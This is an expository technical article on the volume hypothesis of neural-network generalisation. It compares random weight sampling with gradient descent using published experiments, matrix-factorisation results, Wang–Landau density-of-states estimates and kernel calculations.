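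According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise without gradient descent because their design already favours simple functions. Among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that predict well on new data would then fill far more of the space than those that predict badly. If so, gradient descent generalises for much the same reason as picking one of these settings at random.

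### Random networks compute simple functions

Choosing a network's weights at random can make some functions much more likely than others. The smallest example is a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs "yes" when b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. There are sixteen yes-or-no functions of two such inputs, and only two are constant. If we draw b, w₁ and w₂ from the same Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the unit computes a constant function about 55 per cent of the time. It never computes parity, because no single unit can.

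Valle-Pérez and colleagues examined this imbalance in networks in 2019. According to the summary in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), the chance that random weights produce a given function varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity, meaning the length of its shortest description. Teney and colleagues reported in 2024 that an overwhelming share of weight settings produce functions of one characteristic complexity, often a low one. Mingard and colleagues (2025) compared the bias towards simple functions to Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, and found that pushing networks into a "chaotic" regime weakened the bias and harmed generalisation. The weakened bias is consistent with Yang and Salman's finding that large weights and many layers can make an untrained network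 look like white noise.

Not every test supports the volume hypothesis, which predicts that more complex functions have smaller volumes. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated the volume of weight space around random starting points in which a network's behaviour stays nearly the same. The hypothesis implies that larger weights and extra layers should shrink this volume, but the group did not observe that.

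In very wide networks, this kind of simplicity includes low function frequency. A random network of infinite width computes a random mixture of the eigenfunctions of a kernel, which measures how similar a random network's outputs are at two inputs. The variance of each eigenfunction's coefficient is its eigenvalue. This kernel is closely related to the tangent kernel. For two-layer ReLU networks on a circle, its eigenvalues fall as 1/k⁴ at high frequencies, while the tangent kernel's fall as 1/k². A wave's typical height is the square root of its variance, so doubling the frequency cuts the height to a quarter, and the network has little power at high frequencies even before training.

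### Why a random fit might predict well

Suppose that one random draw computes the true function with probability p. Guess and check then needs about 1/p draws at most. A function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs passes n training examples with probability below e^(−εn), so the chance of accepting such a function before reaching the true one is at most about

e^(−εn) / p.

If p is one in a trillion, about 320 examples limit the chance of accepting a function with more than 10 per cent error to roughly 1 per cent. The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. Pakman and colleagues credit versions of the argument to Berchenko and to Buzaglo and colleagues.

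The bound is useless if p is tiny, meaning that random networks almost never compute the true function. The same dependence on the target limits smooth kernels. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, since the bias towards simple functions is a property of the network and the distribution of its weights, whereas whether a region of weight space "generalises well" depends on the target.

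The calculation assumes that a random draw can hit the true function exactly, which happens with probability zero when weights vary continuously. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, removed this restriction for deep ReLU networks. They draw uniformly from all the weight settings that fit the data within a small tolerance, and suppose that a small network with d layers of w units computes the true function almost exactly. A random fit from a large network with D layers of W units is then wrong by more than the tolerance on a share of new inputs of at most about

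wdWD/n,

up to constants and logarithms. Counting the large network's weights would suggest about W²D/n.

Their proof copies the small network into some of the large network's units and switches the rest off with strongly negative biases. A unit that always outputs zero has no effect on later layers, so its outgoing weights can take any value. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, this frees 99 per cent of the weights between layers, so one small network corresponds to an enormous region of large ones. The guarantee is still modest, because if each network has three layers, wdWD is 90,000 and the bound is uninformative until there are more examples than that.

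The result extends to training data with some wrong labels. The proof adds narrow bumps that fit the corrupted examples and leave the function unchanged elsewhere, much like the spikes that Haas and colleagues added to a kernel. If a constant share ε of the labels is wrong, the guaranteed error is at best of order Wε, so with 1,000 units the guarantee is informative only when fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

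### Guess and check on a few images

These theorems don't show how large the effect is in ordinary networks, and experiments can test it directly only on tiny problems. A classifier that guessed at random would match 32 two-class labels about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and 32 ten-class labels about once in 10³² attempts.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, on between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They used guess and check, drawing sets of weights uniformly between −1 and 1 until one classified every training image correctly. The network could fit the training images this well and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Yet the networks they found had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, and far better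 than that of linear models.

That comparison depends on how one groups the networks. Multiplying a ReLU network's weights by a constant lowers its loss without changing any decision, so Chiang and colleagues rescaled each layer before computing the loss, then compared only networks with similar rescaled losses. They noted that without this grouping, gradient descent would do much better, because most of the networks that guess and check found had higher losses. Their comparison therefore leaves out the benefit gradient descent gets from reaching a low loss.

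For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used searches without gradients, such as changing one weight at a time and keeping improvements. The networks found this way also predicted about as well as those trained by gradient descent. The researchers acknowledged that this is not direct support for the volume hypothesis, because a step-by-step search has its own biases.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed the close match between gradient descent and guess and check to the starting weights. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, so training effectively stops early. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, gradient descent from these weights averaged 83.6 per cent test accuracy over 2,000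 networks, against 82.8 per cent for guess and check. With a standard choice of starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent. The accuracy of guess and check did not change, because rescaling a layer does not change which class a ReLU network predicts.

Starting gradient descent from networks found by guess and check improved nearly all of them, although they already fitted every training image. The typical network that fits the training images therefore does not predict well, at least with this few examples.

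Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network, using LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, with up to 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10. Wider networks predicted better after gradient descent, but width made little difference under guess and check. Width also did not change the chance that a random network fitted the data. Extra layers lowered accuracy under guess and check, and either lowered it or left it the same under gradient descent, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth lowers accuracy with larger data sets.

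One of their measurements comes close to measuring the frequency of the function a network computes. They divided the network's output at an image by its steepest slope at any training or test image. The ratio is large when the output is far from the decision boundary relative to how fast it can change. It rose strongly with width under gradient descent and only slightly under guess and check. On this measure, gradient descent made wide networks smoother, relative to the size of their outputs, than guess and check did. But the measure also depends on the network's confidence, and it does not separate one frequency from another.

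### Width and depth in a solvable model

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in matrix factorisation, where the network is a product of weight matrices and has to recover a hidden matrix from a limited number of measurements. They proved that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper.

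A two-by-two matrix shows why. Suppose the hidden matrix has rank one, so its second row is a multiple of its first, and we see three of its entries: 1 and 2 in the first row, and 3 at the start of the second. The missing entry must be 6. A network with one hidden unit multiplies a column of two weights by a row of two weights, so its product always has rank one, and any weights that fit the three known entries give 6. If we widen the hidden layer, each entry becomes a sum of many independent random terms. With suitable scaling, the four entries approach independent Gaussians as the width grows, so the three known entries carry almost no information about the fourth, and guess and check fills it with a random number.

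Depth has the opposite effect. If we multiply many random two-by-two Gaussian matrices, each extra matrix typically halves the product's smaller singular value relative to its larger one. After ten matrices the smaller value is about a thousandth of the larger, so the product is nearly rank one and guess and check tends towards 6 again.

Gradient descent from small weights keeps its preference for low rank as the hidden layer widens, because strong modes still grow first. Here the order of learning, or something tied to it, produces a preference that random sampling loses in a wide network. However, the preference concerns rank, and the network has no function frequencies to order. The benefit of depth also depends on the target having low rank, which may be why the result differs from Peleg and Hein's finding on images.

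### Counting the networks that fit

Pakman and colleagues wanted to study more than 32 examples without drawing random weights until some happened to fit. Their networks have weights of only +1 or −1, so there are finitely many possible networks (2^75,958 for the smallest design). They estimated g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. They call this the density of states, a term from statistical physics for the number of arrangements of a system with a given energy.

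The estimate comes from the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk through the possible networks:

1. Flip a few weights, typically three to nine, and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimate of g. The walk therefore moves readily towards rare kinds of network and reluctantly towards common ones.
3. Multiply the estimate of g at the current pair of accuracies by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.
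4. When the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, replace f by its square root and continue.

Once f is very close to 1, the estimates have settled. Several walks ran in parallel over overlapping ranges of accuracy and exchanged networks. The longest run took 645 hours, almost four weeks.

Pakman and colleagues compared random sampling with gradient descent adapted to binary weights, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. The table gives their results for the smallest network, in per cent. The score for random sampling is the most common test accuracy among networks that classify every training image correctly. The last column shows the share of random sampling's error that gradient descent removed.

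| Data set | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap, points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 42% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 50% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 54% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 | 38% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 | 28% |

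Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows. In percentage points, the advantage was smaller with 600 training images than with 30 in all twelve comparisons, which cover two data sets, three network designs, and training with full or small batches. But between 300 and 600 images, it grew in four of the twelve.

The conclusion also depends on how the gap between the methods is measured. Accuracy has a ceiling of 100%, so the gap in percentage points usually narrows when both methods improve. Measured by the share of errors removed, the advantage of full-batch gradient descent grew on MNIST for all three designs and shrank on Fashion-MNIST for all three. The narrowing is therefore real on Fashion-MNIST but partly an effect of the ceiling on MNIST.

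### Evidence for the volume hypothesis

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the most favourable evidence in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They estimated a similar density for networks with continuous weights on four tasks, using techniques from molecular dynamics, the simulation of moving atoms. They define entropy as the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the test performance that occupied the largest volume was as good as or better than that of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

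Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Peleg and Hein to the amount of data, since Yang and colleagues trained on much more. Their own experiments are consistent with this, but do not reach a dataset size at which the two methods perform equally well. At 600 images, gradient descent was still ahead in every comparison, by 5.4 to 13.5 points.

The advantage for random sampling also depends on width. In one of the four tasks it disappeared when the network was 1,000 units wide, and the version published in 2026 reports that it is more pronounced in narrower networks. This fits poorly with a hypothesis meant to explain why heavily overparameterised networks generalise. The effect of width agrees with Peleg and Hein's finding that width helps gradient descent more than it helps random sampling, although in Pakman and colleagues' binary networks greater width slightly raised the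 accuracy of random sampling.

Practical training cannot work by drawing networks at random, and supporters of the hypothesis do not claim that it does. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate that the chance of drawing a network that behaves like a trained language model with 31 million parameters is one in a number with 360 million zeros. They think training probably does not sample every low-loss setting in proportion to its probability at initialisation. They defend a weaker version, in which the chance that training ends in a given low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume. Their finding that overfitted networks sit in smaller regions than networks that generalise supports this version.

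*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) only partly supports the weaker version. It reports that gradient descent has a modest bias towards larger regions, and that some small regions contain networks that predict better than those in the largest, although training is unlikely to find them.

Scherlis and Belrose also suggest why networks trained with optimisers such as Adam sometimes generalise worse than those trained with plain gradient descent. They say that rescaling each step partly undoes the unevenness of the map from weights to functions, which weakens the map's bias towards simple functions.

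### A typical fit and an average fit

A gap in generalisation between gradient descent and guess and check reflects everything gradient descent contributes, including the starting weights, the short distance it moves, the features it learns, the margin it builds up and the order in which it learns. The gap is therefore weak evidence that spectral bias explains generalisation. A close match would be stronger evidence against that explanation, because guess and check has no order of learning.

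In very wide networks we can calculate the gap, and it doesn't depend on the order of learning. Guess and check returns a random function from the mixture described above, restricted to functions that fit the labels. The average of these functions is the minimum-norm interpolant for the same kernel. Gradient descent reaches this average, whatever order it learns in, if it trains only the output weights and starts them at zero. Under the squared loss, the expected error of a random fit equals that of the average fit plus the variance of the fits around it, so random sampling can never beat the average fit in expectation.

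The eight points on a circle, again labelled by cos θ, show how large the scatter can be. We give the random functions the same average power as cos θ and let their average level vary freely. We measure the error as a fraction of the power of cos θ.

| Eigenvalue at frequency k | Error of the average fit | Error of a typical random fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/k² | 0.3% | 25% |
| 1/k⁴ | less than 0.001% | 0.8% |

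In each comparison, both methods use the same kernel, so they have the same bias toward low frequencies. The random fit does better with the second kernel, which has a stronger bias. With both kernels, though, most of the random fit's error is high-frequency scatter between the points, which gradient descent from zero never adds.

With the first kernel, the scatter equals 2/n of the target's power for n points, so it falls from 25 per cent at eight points to 2 per cent at a hundred. The gap in error between random sampling and gradient descent shrinks with more data, but the error of the average fit shrinks faster, so gradient descent removes a growing share of random sampling's errors. In Pakman and colleagues' full-batch results on MNIST, the gap also shrinks and the share also grows. However, their networks are finite, have binary weights and train every layer, so this calculation may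 not explain those results.
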